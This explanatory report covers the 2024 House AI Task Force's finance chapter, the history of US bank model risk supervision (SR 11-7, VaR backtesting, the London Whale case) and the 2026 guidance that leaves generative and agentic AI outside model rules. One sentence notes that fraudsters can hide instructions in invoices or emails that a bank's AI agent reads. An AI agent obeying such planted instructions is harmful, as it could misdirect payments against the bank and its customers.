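# The 2024 House AI Task Force report and financial regulators' experience of supervising models

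## What did the House Task Force report say about AI in finance?

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, twelve from each party, who worked out what Congress might do about AI. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set it up in February 2024. According to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024), its mandate was to explore how the country could keep its lead in AI while considering guardrails against "current and emerging threats". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. They delivered their report on 17 December 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. The last chapter, on pages 221 to 238, deals with financial services.

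The report is advice from legislators to legislators. It changed no law, and the Task Force endorsed no specific bill, as DLA Piper noted in *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). In the finance chapter, the Task Force argues that Congress should build on existing agencies because financial firms have used AI for decades and government agencies already oversee those firms.

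### Who oversees US banks

Several federal agencies share bank regulation in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. The National Credit Union Administration oversees credit unions, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces consumer law across much of the industry.

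These agencies write regulations under statutes that Congress passes, and both are legally binding. They also publish guidance on good practice, but a bank doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. Supervision is the continuing examination of individual banks by government examiners, who read internal records, question staff and tell managers what to fix. Guidance matters in practice mostly because examiners judge banks against it. Most of what examiners find stays confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they do their work.

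Bank examination also covers only part of the sector. The U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* counted insurers, broker-dealers, investment advisers, money transmitters and financial technology companies as financial institutions alongside banks. State regulators or the Securities and Exchange Commission, rather than bank examiners, supervise many of those firms.

### The history in the chapter

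Much of the chapter's material came from the House Financial Services Committee's AI Working Group, a bipartisan group of twelve members. Patrick McHenry and Maxine Waters, the committee's leading Republican and Democrat, had formed it in January 2024. Two of its members, French Hill and Brittany Pettersen, also sat on the Task Force. The Working Group held six roundtables with regulators, companies and consumer advocates between January and May, and in July the committee's staff published an account of them, *AI Innovation Explored*. The Task Force took its history of AI in finance from an appendix to that staff report.

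The history begins in the 1980s with expert systems, programs meant to imitate a specialist's reasoning. Programmers wrote a specialist's judgments as rules, which the program applied to each new case. General Electric used such rules to assess the quality of commercial loans. In 1989 the Fair Isaac Corporation introduced the FICO score, which combines factors such as payment history, credit utilization and length of credit history into a number that lenders use to judge borrowers. In the 1990s the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), then a new Treasury bureau, used AI to flag suspicious transactions for its analysts. Banks and payment processors later added their own fraud-detection systems.

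One failure in this history came after Wall Street firms took up program trading, in which a computer places orders when preset conditions hold. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6%, and the committee staff wrote that algorithmic trading had made the crash worse. A widely used strategy called portfolio insurance shows how that could happen. Its programs sold stock-index futures as prices fell, which pushed prices lower and triggered more selling. Each program worked as its designers intended. The damage came from many programs selling at once, a risk that a check of any single firm's program would probably have missed.

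Gorfine (2025) later gave a House subcommittee a similar chronology, saying that AI in finance "is not new" and describing a "steady progression" from investment analytics in the 1980s to fraud detection in the 1990s, then to consumer underwriting and cybersecurity in the 2000s.

How much the history proves depends on what counts as AI. The committee staff used the definition in a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set. That definition includes both a credit-scoring formula from 1989 and a present-day chatbot, but the staff wrote that generative AI differs from the predictive tools that finance has used for decades. Generative AI produces text, images or code in response to open-ended requests. A credit score is a single number that a lender can later compare with who repaid, but there is no equally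 obvious way to test a paragraph of advice to a customer.

Agentic AI differs even more from the older tools. It carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as starting a payment. Program trading also acted without a person approving each step, but it followed conditions that someone had set beforehand, whereas an AI agent works out many of its steps as it goes. Most of the generative tools that companies described to the Working Group in 2024 acted less independently. For instance, a debt collector used a language model to draft messages, and a human checked each one for legal compliance before it went out.

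Some of the sourcing is also weak. The staff's figure that over 75% of financial companies used at least one kind of advanced computing in 2022 comes from a survey by Nvidia, which sells the chips. The staff cited a page from Perplexity, an AI search engine, for part of the general history of AI. Both the staff and the Task Force relied on the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* for the claim of "decades" of use. That study is a better and more cautious source. It describes firms using AI to augment lending models and only "more sparingly" to make lending decisions.

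### Findings and recommendations

The chapter's six findings are more cautious than the history might suggest. The Task Force wrote that AI "presents an opportunity to transform" financial services, as quoted in *Congressional task force recommends favorable regulatory environment for AI adoption* (2024) from ABA Banking Journal, the American Bankers Association's news outlet. It also found that small firms can be at a disadvantage in adopting AI, that data quality and data security "are paramount", and that policy must not ignore the risks. The Task Force also found that some regulators already use AI to detect breaches of their rules.

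These sentences reflect concerns raised at the roundtables. Small institutions rarely have the data or staff to build their own systems, so they buy them, and may then know less about how the systems work or whether someone has corrupted them. The Federal Reserve's representatives worried about a "monoculture of models", in which many institutions depend on the same outside suppliers. One panelist feared herd behaviour in trading, and the staff pointed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when the market fell 9% within minutes as similar algorithms sold at the same moment, a problem also seen in 1987.

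Members of Congress raised bias more persistently than any other issue. Automated tools trained on flawed or biased data can produce harmful outputs, and the National Law Review's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) listed this risk first among the chapter's key findings. Companies answered that AI could widen access to credit. One lender said it had approved 40% more loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers with an AI underwriting product than it would have with traditional scores, and another participant reported a 177% rise in approvals for Black applicants. The companies were reporting on their own products, and readers cannot check the figures because the staff identified participants only by type ("a credit union", "a digital debt collector").

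The six recommendations to Congress are to:

- foster an environment in which financial firms can responsibly adopt AI;
- encourage and support regulators in building up their expertise with AI;
- maintain consumer and investor protections where firms use AI in finance and housing;
- consider the merits of regulatory "sandboxes", in which firms or regulators try out AI applications under supervision;
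- support a principles-based approach to regulation that can accommodate rapid technological change;
- ensure that regulations do not keep small firms from adopting AI tools.

Either party could easily accept most of this list, but it leaves the difficult choices open. For example, more expertise at the agencies costs money. Several agencies had told the Working Group that they struggled to attract technical staff on their existing budgets, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development said its budget limited its ability to regulate AI.

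### Why existing regulators?

The Task Force's principles for the whole report help explain its recommendations. One is to ask whether a problem involving AI is actually new. The members wrote that some risks are "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not ...". Many others are familiar harms, such as fraud or discrimination, that people now commit with a different tool. Two other principles are to rely on each sector's regulators and to proceed incrementally.

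Applied to finance, the reasoning is roughly as follows. If a harm predates AI, a law against it probably already exists. If that law is technology-neutral, meaning it applies to the conduct whatever tool the firm used, it covers AI without amendment. The agency that has enforced the law for years also knows the industry better than a new AI agency would.

Credit denials best illustrate how existing law already applies to AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons when they turn someone down. The CFPB told the Working Group that a lender breaks this law if it uses AI and cannot explain the adverse outcome. A lender therefore cannot lawfully reject people using a model that is too complex to explain. The CFPB added that many companies had programmed their systems to make outcomes explainable.

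The example works because every lender must explain every denial, and the applicant notices when no reasons arrive. The same statute's ban on discrimination is harder to enforce against an opaque model, because an applicant sees only one decision and not the pattern. In response to the worry that a lack of explainability would make bias harder to detect, the regulators at the roundtables said that AI does not excuse a firm from complying with the law. That is legally correct, but it leaves open how anyone would find a violation. Lee (2025), testifying to the same House subcommittee as Gorfine, warned of a widening wealth gap and reduced access to homeownership, and urged Congress to provide safeguards against AI's risks to consumers.

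Some agencies told the Working Group that they needed no legislation to deal with AI, others thought that legislation could help, and certain agencies expected gaps to appear as the technology spread. The committee staff therefore advised Congress to make regulators enforce existing laws and to "assess regulatory gaps". The Task Force likewise stated as a principle that when an issue has emerged recently, Congress must "more thoroughly consider how well existing regulatory regimes address that issue".

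### The missing supervisory record

The Task Force established that banks have used AI, broadly defined, for a long time, but its finance chapter offered no evidence on how well supervisors oversaw that use. It didn't report what examiners found when they looked at banks' models, how often they forced changes, or what losses bad models caused despite supervision. Long use alone doesn't show that oversight was good, since poor oversight and some luck could also explain it.

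In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued detailed guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should test, approve and monitor their quantitative models, a practice called model risk management. The guidance was still in force when the Task Force reported, but the report's finance chapter mentions neither SR 11-7 nor model risk management by name. The omission is odd because the guidance is the strongest evidence available for the claim that financial regulators know how to handle AI.

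The second panel at the Working Group's roundtable of 1 May 2024 included a large bank, a midsize bank and several technology suppliers. Roundtable participants said that complying with risk management guidance was a challenge, and one suggested adding "AI-specific updates" to model risk management frameworks. The staff report covers this in two sentences and does not record what the panelist wanted changed. The suggestion came from someone with reason to know the framework, but the Task Force's chapter does not include it.

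### Reception

Industry liked the report. The chief executive of the American Fintech Council (2024), a trade group for financial technology companies, said the group "wholeheartedly agrees" with the recommendations and asked Congress to follow them with legislation. The bankers' association reported the chapter without criticism, under a headline about a "favorable regulatory environment". America's Credit Unions had already welcomed the July staff report as consistent with its own position. Route Fifty reported in *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) that Obernolte spoke of investors' "fear and mistrust" about AI regulation and hoped a bipartisan document would give them some confidence.

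Most commentators outside the industry wrote about the report as a whole, and they disagreed about its reliance on sector regulators. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) contains fifteen responses. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, praised the sectoral approach as practical and precise. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, objected that regulators who act only after harm has occurred will allow preventable harms. Her objection applies less to banks than to most industries, since bank examiners can step in before a customer loses anything. Whether they do so in practice has to be judged from the supervisory record.

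Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, doubted that the report would shape legislation at all, given the incoming Trump administration's preference for light regulation. Hill, who became chairman of the House Financial Services Committee in 2025, later promoted a bill for AI "innovation labs" at the financial regulators. The committee did, however, cite the report and his service on the Task Force as background to the bill.

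## How did bank supervisors oversee models before generative AI?

Banks had relied on models for decades, as the Task Force pointed out, and US supervisors had written about them well before SR 11-7. The OCC issued a bulletin on credit-score modelling in 1997 (OCC, 2026). Its *Model Validation* (2000) gave broader advice to all national banks. The agency had seen several banks rely on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, which seriously hurt their profits and reputations. In many more cases, a bank had avoided a large loss only by luck. The OCC therefore asked banks to have someone independent review a model's logic, and to compare the model with other models and its predictions with what later happened.

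The bank tests its own models, and the examiner checks that testing but doesn't certify the models. *Validation of Credit Rating and Scoring Models*, the closing slides from an OCC workshop on credit scoring, describes validation as work "done by the bank" and not a "pass-fail" test. In its opening remarks at the workshop, the OCC called the process "ongoing, critically dependent on expertise, and costly".

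The 2008 financial crisis showed that many models fitted to years of rising house prices had badly underestimated how many mortgages could fail at once. The agencies did not name the crisis in SR 11-7, referring only to "supervisory and industry experience over the past several years". But they warned, in a passage that closely fits the crisis, that loss estimates can become too optimistic in good times, when recent data contain little sign of stress.

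### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The earlier bulletin dealt mainly with validation, in which people independent of a model's developers check that it works as intended and within known limits. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, also covered how banks build models, use them and assign responsibility for them.

The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions "to process input data into quantitative estimates". A model has an input component, a processing component and a reporting component that turns the estimates into information managers can use. The inputs may be judgments, such as a loan officer's rating of a company's management, as long as the output is numerical. The definition therefore covers a simple spreadsheet as well as a neural network that estimates defaults. The guidance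 did not cover methods without numerical output, but the agencies said in a footnote that banks should control those rigorously too.

Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. It has two main sources. The first is a mistake in the theory, data or code that makes the output inaccurate. The second is misuse, which can make even a sound model dangerous. For example, a bank might build an accurate model for borrowers with long credit histories and then apply it to students who have none. Misuse can also happen without anyone deciding to use the model differently, because customers and markets change after a model is built.

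The agencies' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. These reviewers need a reason to look for faults, so they should be separate from the developers, and their pay shouldn't reward agreement. They also need enough technical skill to find the faults and enough standing to get managers to act on them. The Federal Reserve and OCC doubted that a model's users could do this job alone, because people rarely question a result that works in their favour.

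### One credit-scoring model from start to finish

A bank might want to score car loan applicants by estimating the chance that each will fall 90 days behind on payments within two years.

The developers start with a written statement of the model's purpose. They choose past loans to train the model on and show that those borrowers resemble new applicants. If the bank buys outside data, they record how the outside borrowers differ. They test extreme values to find where the model becomes unreliable. They document their choices in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and its assumptions.

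People who didn't build the model and have no stake in its approval then examine its conceptual soundness. They ask whether the variables make sense, whether the data suit the purpose, and whether another method would work better. They also change the inputs slightly to test whether the model is stable. It would be unstable if a 1% rise in an applicant's income moved the estimated chance of default from 4% to 9%.

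Under the guidance, if validators find significant deficiencies in a model, the bank shouldn't use it, or should allow it only "under very tight constraints" until the deficiencies are fixed. If a new product has too little history for proper validation, the bank should tell senior managers and add other controls, perhaps a cap on the number of loans.

Once a model is approved, the bank adds it to its inventory, a central list of all its models. Each entry records the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. The inventory helps the bank notice when several models depend on the same data or assumption and could all be affected by one mistake.

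Ongoing monitoring begins when the bank first uses the model for a real loan. Staff check that the incoming data are still accurate and that only authorised people have altered the code. They compare the model's scores with a benchmark, such as data from a credit bureau. They also count how often loan officers overrule the model. If officers do so often, or if their decisions turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revision.

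Outcomes analysis compares the predictions with what borrowers did. If the model gave 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 80 should default. If 130 did, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the bank would have to look for another, such as car dealers sending it riskier customers. Because waiting two years for results is slow, the Federal Reserve and OCC also asked for "early warning" measures, which in this case could include missed first payments. They also asked banks to review each model at least once a year.

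The same principles applied to models that banks bought. If the supplier would not reveal its code, the bank had to rely more on benchmarks and on varying the inputs, and to track the model's results among its own customers. The OCC had already said that even popular products needed checking, because banks that tested suppliers' models often found material errors.

Internal auditors then review the validation process without repeating the validation itself. They check whether the model inventory is complete, whether validations happened on time and whether the validators were independent in practice.

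A government examiner can ask for all of these records. The examiner can also ask how often validators have forced a change, because the agencies treated a pattern of such changes as evidence that validators had influence. An examiner who finds the process weak can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that managers correct a problem. The agency can also lower the bank's confidential rating and, in serious cases, issue a public order or a fine. Its legal power comes from statutes against "unsafe or unsound" banking, since the guidance itself was not legally binding. The OCC had connected model validation to that standard in 2000, when it called managing risk with unvalidated models "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice".

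### A test with numbers

Outcomes analysis is most straightforward for trading models. Most large banks calculate a value-at-risk (VaR), a daily loss that they should exceed only rarely. If a bank reports a VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than $10 million on 1% of days. Backtesting means counting the days when losses exceed the VaR, called exceedances. Over 250 trading days, or roughly a year, a correct model gives 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceedances on average.

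The count varies by chance. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceedances is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities for zero to four exceedances gives 89.2%, which leaves 10.8% for five or more. A supervisor who rejected every model with five exceedances would therefore reject about one correct model in nine.

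If the bank loses more than its VaR on 3% of days instead of 1%, it should see 7.5 exceedances a year on average, but it will still see four or fewer in about 12.8% of years. If trading results follow a normal distribution, this model's VaR is about a fifth too low.

No single cut-off avoids both mistakes, so the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries that agrees common standards, divided the results into three zones. The table uses the probabilities in the Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) to show how often models of different quality fall in each zone.

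| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Correct model (1%) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model's zone affected how much capital the bank had to hold. A bank that used its own model had to hold capital against trading losses equal to a multiple of its VaR. The multiplier was 3 in the green zone, rose from 3.4 to 3.85 across the yellow zone, and reached 4 in the red. In the yellow zone the bank had to prove that its model was sound to avoid the increase. In the red zone the increase was almost automatic. The Basel Committee acknowledged that the test had limited power, and the table shows that a model with twice the proper rate of exceedances lands in the green zone 44% of the time. The Committee still preferred the test to relying on supervisors'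 judgment alone, and it kept a backtesting framework in its later *Application guidance* (2019).

The test works because trading produces a measurable result every day, or hundreds a year. It also relies on daily results being independent, but in a crisis ten bad days may all have the same cause. Credit scoring meets these conditions less well. A bank has thousands of borrowers, but it waits years for the results, and many borrowers default together in a recession. It also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Severe recessions are rare, so a model that forecasts losses in one can rarely be tested against actual results.

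### The London Whale

Less than ten months after the agencies issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase adopted a VaR model that went against much of that guidance. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of its London traders took positions so big that rivals called him the London Whale. In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own. The bank temporarily raised its overall limit, and the office, rather than cut its positions, hurried through a new VaR model that its own staff had developed. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million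 to $66 million. This put the office back under its limit although the portfolio was no safer, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

JPMorgan did have a separate model review group, but an internal task force at the bank found in a January 2013 report that the group's review of the model had been weak. The developer had never built a VaR model. The calculation ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied figures by hand from one to the next. The reviewers saw this and asked for the process to be automated, but they approved the model anyway, and nobody made sure the work was done.

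One formula also mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the developer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula gave a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR, though the mistake may not have caused the whole drop.

The bank abandoned the model on 10 May 2012 and restated the office's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. Backtesting could have offered little protection, because the bank used the new model for only about 70 trading days. Over that period, a correct model would produce 0.7 exceedances on average, and one with a true exceedance rate of 3% would produce about two.

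The OCC supervised the bank that held the portfolio. According to the subcommittee, JPMorgan had disclosed the limit breaches and a new model that would sharply reduce the VaR in routine reports to the OCC, but examiners didn't follow up. The bank had also omitted important data about the portfolio from its reports, so the OCC was not solely to blame. The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate whenever a bank adopts a model that substantially lowers its reported risk.

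The written guidance is hard to blame. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC had warned that spreadsheets were especially prone to model risk and that users seldom challenge convenient results. The OCC had written in 2000 that changes to a model "can also help evade risk limits or disguise losses". Twelve years later, supervisors missed that danger when it appeared in a bank's reports to them.

### Did the guidance make models better?

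A single case can't show how well the regime worked. A bank that stops a bad model before using it has no reason to announce it, and examiners' findings are mostly confidential, so failures are far easier to see than successes. Better evidence would come from comparing errors in banks' models before and after the 2011 guidance, or comparing banks under the guidance with similar banks outside it, but nobody seems to have published either study. The second comparison was possible for a while because the FDIC adopted the guidance only in June 2017, although most of the banks it supervises are small and use fewer models.

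Research on trading models gives some indirect evidence. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2002), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, studied six large US banks already subject to backtesting. The banks' value-at-risk (VaR) figures were generally too cautious, but losses could exceed them by a wide margin, and the days when this happened came in clusters. The banks' elaborate models forecast no better than a simple statistical model of their past profits and losses. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that after a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the following quarter. This suggests that the banks with the most to gain from a low estimate tended to produce one, which is the problem that effective challenge is supposed to solve. Neither study measured the effect of SR 11-7.

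Supervisors could make a large bank rework its models when they had a sanction to impose. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to pay out capital to shareholders, partly because of weaknesses in how the bank projected revenues and losses in a crisis. Citigroup had to hold back a planned dividend increase, and its 2015 plan passed. It is unknown whether the revised projections were more accurate, because the hypothetical crisis they described never happened.

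Banks objected to the cost of complying. The OCC had conceded in 2000 that validation "can be costly, particularly for smaller banks", and banks were expected to do considerably more under the 2011 guidance. They also complained that examiners enforced the guidance as if it were law. Its wording made that easy, because the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that "all banks should" bring their practices into line with it and referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations". A bank could argue that the guidance was voluntary, but it would have to make that argument to the agency that set its rating.

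The agencies replied in September 2018 with a joint statement that guidance lacks the force of law and that they take no enforcement action over departures from it. Two trade groups, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, asked them to make this a binding rule, which they did in 2021. Examiners could still cite guidance as an example of safe practice when they criticised a bank, so the rule may have changed less in practice than on paper. The agencies replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* cites both "industry feedback" and fifteen years of supervisory experience for the change.

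## Does that oversight cover generative AI and AI agents?

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, with new guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the agencies' reason for the exclusion, which is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Sixteen months earlier, the Task Force had recommended relying on these same regulators, partly because finance had so much experience with AI.

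Examiners can still review a bank's chatbot, because banks have to operate safely and obey the law whatever software they use. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that by June examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) reminded bankers that they remained responsible for the risks. But examiners and bankers had no agreed description of good practice.

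### How SR 26-2 differs from SR 11-7

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, even a simple spreadsheet | A "complex" quantitative method; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them don't count |
| Which banks | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, plus smaller ones with significant model risk |
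| Generative and agentic AI | No mention; methods without numerical output fell outside the definition | Excluded |
| Validation | Conceptual soundness, monitoring and outcomes analysis, with a review of each model at least once a year | The same main elements, scaled to the bank's model risk |
| Force | Not binding, but examiners could cite it when criticising a bank | No enforceable standards; departing from it does not in itself bring criticism |

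The new definition of a model excludes by name the newest systems in the Task Force's history of AI in finance. It would probably also exclude most of the expert systems of the 1980s, because they ran on fixed rules. It still covers credit scores, statistical fraud detection and neural networks that predict defaults. It would also cover JPMorgan's value-at-risk model, because that model applied statistical theory, even though it ran on spreadsheets.

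Banks will often combine systems that the guidance covers with systems that it doesn't. A lender might use a language model to summarise an applicant's business plan and feed the summary into a conventional credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but not the language model, although a mistake in the summary would change the score.

Managers also have more freedom to decide how much checking a model needs. The consultancy CRA (2026) advised banks that they must be able to defend those decisions, and said many would need significant effort to measure how much business depends on each model.

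The agencies describe the guidance's legal force slightly differently. The OCC wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) has the same sentence, but with the word "alone" after "guidance". This wording makes it clearer that examiners can still object to the danger when a bank lends on the basis of a broken model. The OCC's examiners presumably can too, because the statutes against unsafe banking haven't changed.

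The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of its efforts to "reduce unnecessary burden" and focus examinations on risk. Those aims explain the lighter treatment of small banks, but the only reason the agencies gave for excluding generative AI was its novelty. Novelty is a better reason to write separate guidance than to have none. Two weeks later, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2026) that AI's risks and benefits were "now more tangible and clear". Her example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software.

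The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not seem to have issued it by early December 2026. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers had to sort out agentic AI for themselves, and cited a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. That figure is less alarming than it looks because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021.

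### Where the old tests break down

A bank has no outcome like loan defaults to count when checking a chatbot that answers customers' questions. If a customer asks whether she can skip a mortgage payment, many answers would be acceptable, but the chatbot could also make many kinds of mistakes, such as quoting the wrong fee, leaving out a legal disclosure or describing the terms of a different loan.

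The bank can have people grade a sample of answers. Suppose they grade 1,000 and find no serious errors. If the true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of a clean sample would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%, so the bank can be fairly confident the rate is below 0.3%. But with a million conversations a month, a 0.3% rate would still mean 3,000 serious errors. The calculation also assumes that the questions in the sample resemble those customers will ask, including attempts to trick the system.

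Most banks buy generative models or build on a supplier's model. SR 11-7 allowed for suppliers that hide their code, but validators could usually find out what kinds of data went into a purchased credit score. Developers of large language models rarely disclose their training data in detail, so a bank can't easily tell whether that data included the questions used to test the model. Validators would also struggle to judge conceptual soundness, since even the developer can't fully explain why the model gives a particular answer.

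The Bank Service Company Act gives the bank agencies some power over suppliers by letting them examine companies that perform certain services for banks, though it is less clear how far this power extends to developers of general-purpose AI. In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on managing suppliers (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They were still collecting comments in November, when they extended the deadline.

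A model may also change after the bank approves it. If validation takes three months and the supplier updates the model every two months, the validators will always report on a version that customers no longer use. A bank can sometimes pay to keep an old version, but usually only until the supplier retires it. Bank staff can change the system's behaviour too, by editing its instructions or the documents it draws on.

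Agents add the problem that a mistake, such as a wrong payment, may take effect before anyone sees it. A wrong credit score, by contrast, does no harm until a lender uses it. The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time (0.99^20), if the errors are independent. Fraudsters can also mislead an agent by hiding instructions in the invoices or emails it reads.

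### Many banks, one model

Even perfect validation at every bank would miss the danger of the "monoculture of models" that worried the Federal Reserve's representatives at the roundtables.

Suppose 20 banks each use a model with a 5% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one bank a year will have a failure, whether the models are different or the same. If the models fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 90 million. If all 20 banks use the same model, and any failure affects all of them at once, the chance is 5%. A validator at any one bank would find the same 5% chance of failure in both cases.

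If banks all used the same lending model, they could all reject the same applicant, so shopping around would no longer help. A shared model could also lead many banks to cut credit at once in a downturn.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, which the committee staff give as an example of this danger, was more complicated than their account of similar algorithms selling at once. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, investigated and described a chain reaction between different kinds of program. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.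 The futures price stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

The programs on the two sides of these trades followed different strategies. Persuading banks to buy from different AI suppliers would reduce the risk of identical mistakes, but the suppliers' systems could still react badly to one another. Finding either problem requires looking across institutions, and supervisors are better placed to do that than any bank because they could compare the inventories of all the banks they examine. They have begun to worry about these risks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

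### The case for extending the old principles

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was more optimistic. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argued that examiners already have tools for making sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even though the agencies had stopped short of issuing rules. Lael Brainard made a similar point as a Federal Reserve governor in 2018, calling the existing model risk guidance "a good place to start" (Risk.net, *Fed's Brainard wary of black box AI models in consumer credit*). She was talking about machine learning in general, several years before banks had today's kind of chatbots.

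Much of SR 11-7 can apply to AI systems that don't produce numbers. A bank can list its AI systems in an inventory, restrict what each may do, and give independent reviewers the authority to block one. The extra controls that the 2011 guidance recommended for products with too little history would also suit AI agents. For example, a bank might cap the size of each payment an agent makes.

Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, advises banks to put their riskiest AI systems through their existing model risk programmes. He concedes that those programmes are harder to apply when a model's outputs vary, when someone else trained it, or when the supplier keeps updating it. He recommends that banks record each gap and the control they use to compensate for it.

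This is sensible, but it works only if the other control is good enough, as it often will be for narrow tasks. A language model that sorts complaints into twelve categories can be scored against human reviewers, much as a bank would test an older model. For open-ended advice or independent action, the bank may never have enough evidence of accuracy to justify approving the system on that basis. It then has to limit the damage a mistake can do, by restricting what the system can reach or by requiring a person's approval. Both sides of the argument accept most of the old principles about responsibility and independent review. They disagree mainly about whether such limits can make up for weak evidence.

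### The OCC's framework for AI

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November, gives examiners a framework that relies heavily on such limits. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, under the same broad 2020 definition that the committee staff used. In AI research, the word usually means a system far more capable than people. The OCC added that SR 26-2 still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is mostly for generative and agentic AI.

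The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an AI system makes bad loans, the bank has a credit risk, and it should manage that risk as it manages others. The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars:

- purpose, or what the system is allowed to do;
- risk, or what happens if its output or action is wrong;
- control, the measures that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions;
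- oversight, or who monitors the system and who is accountable for it;
- resilience, the bank's ability to contain a failure and keep working;
- assurance, the evidence that the controls continue to work.

The OCC also offers an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The tier may depend on the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less; in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

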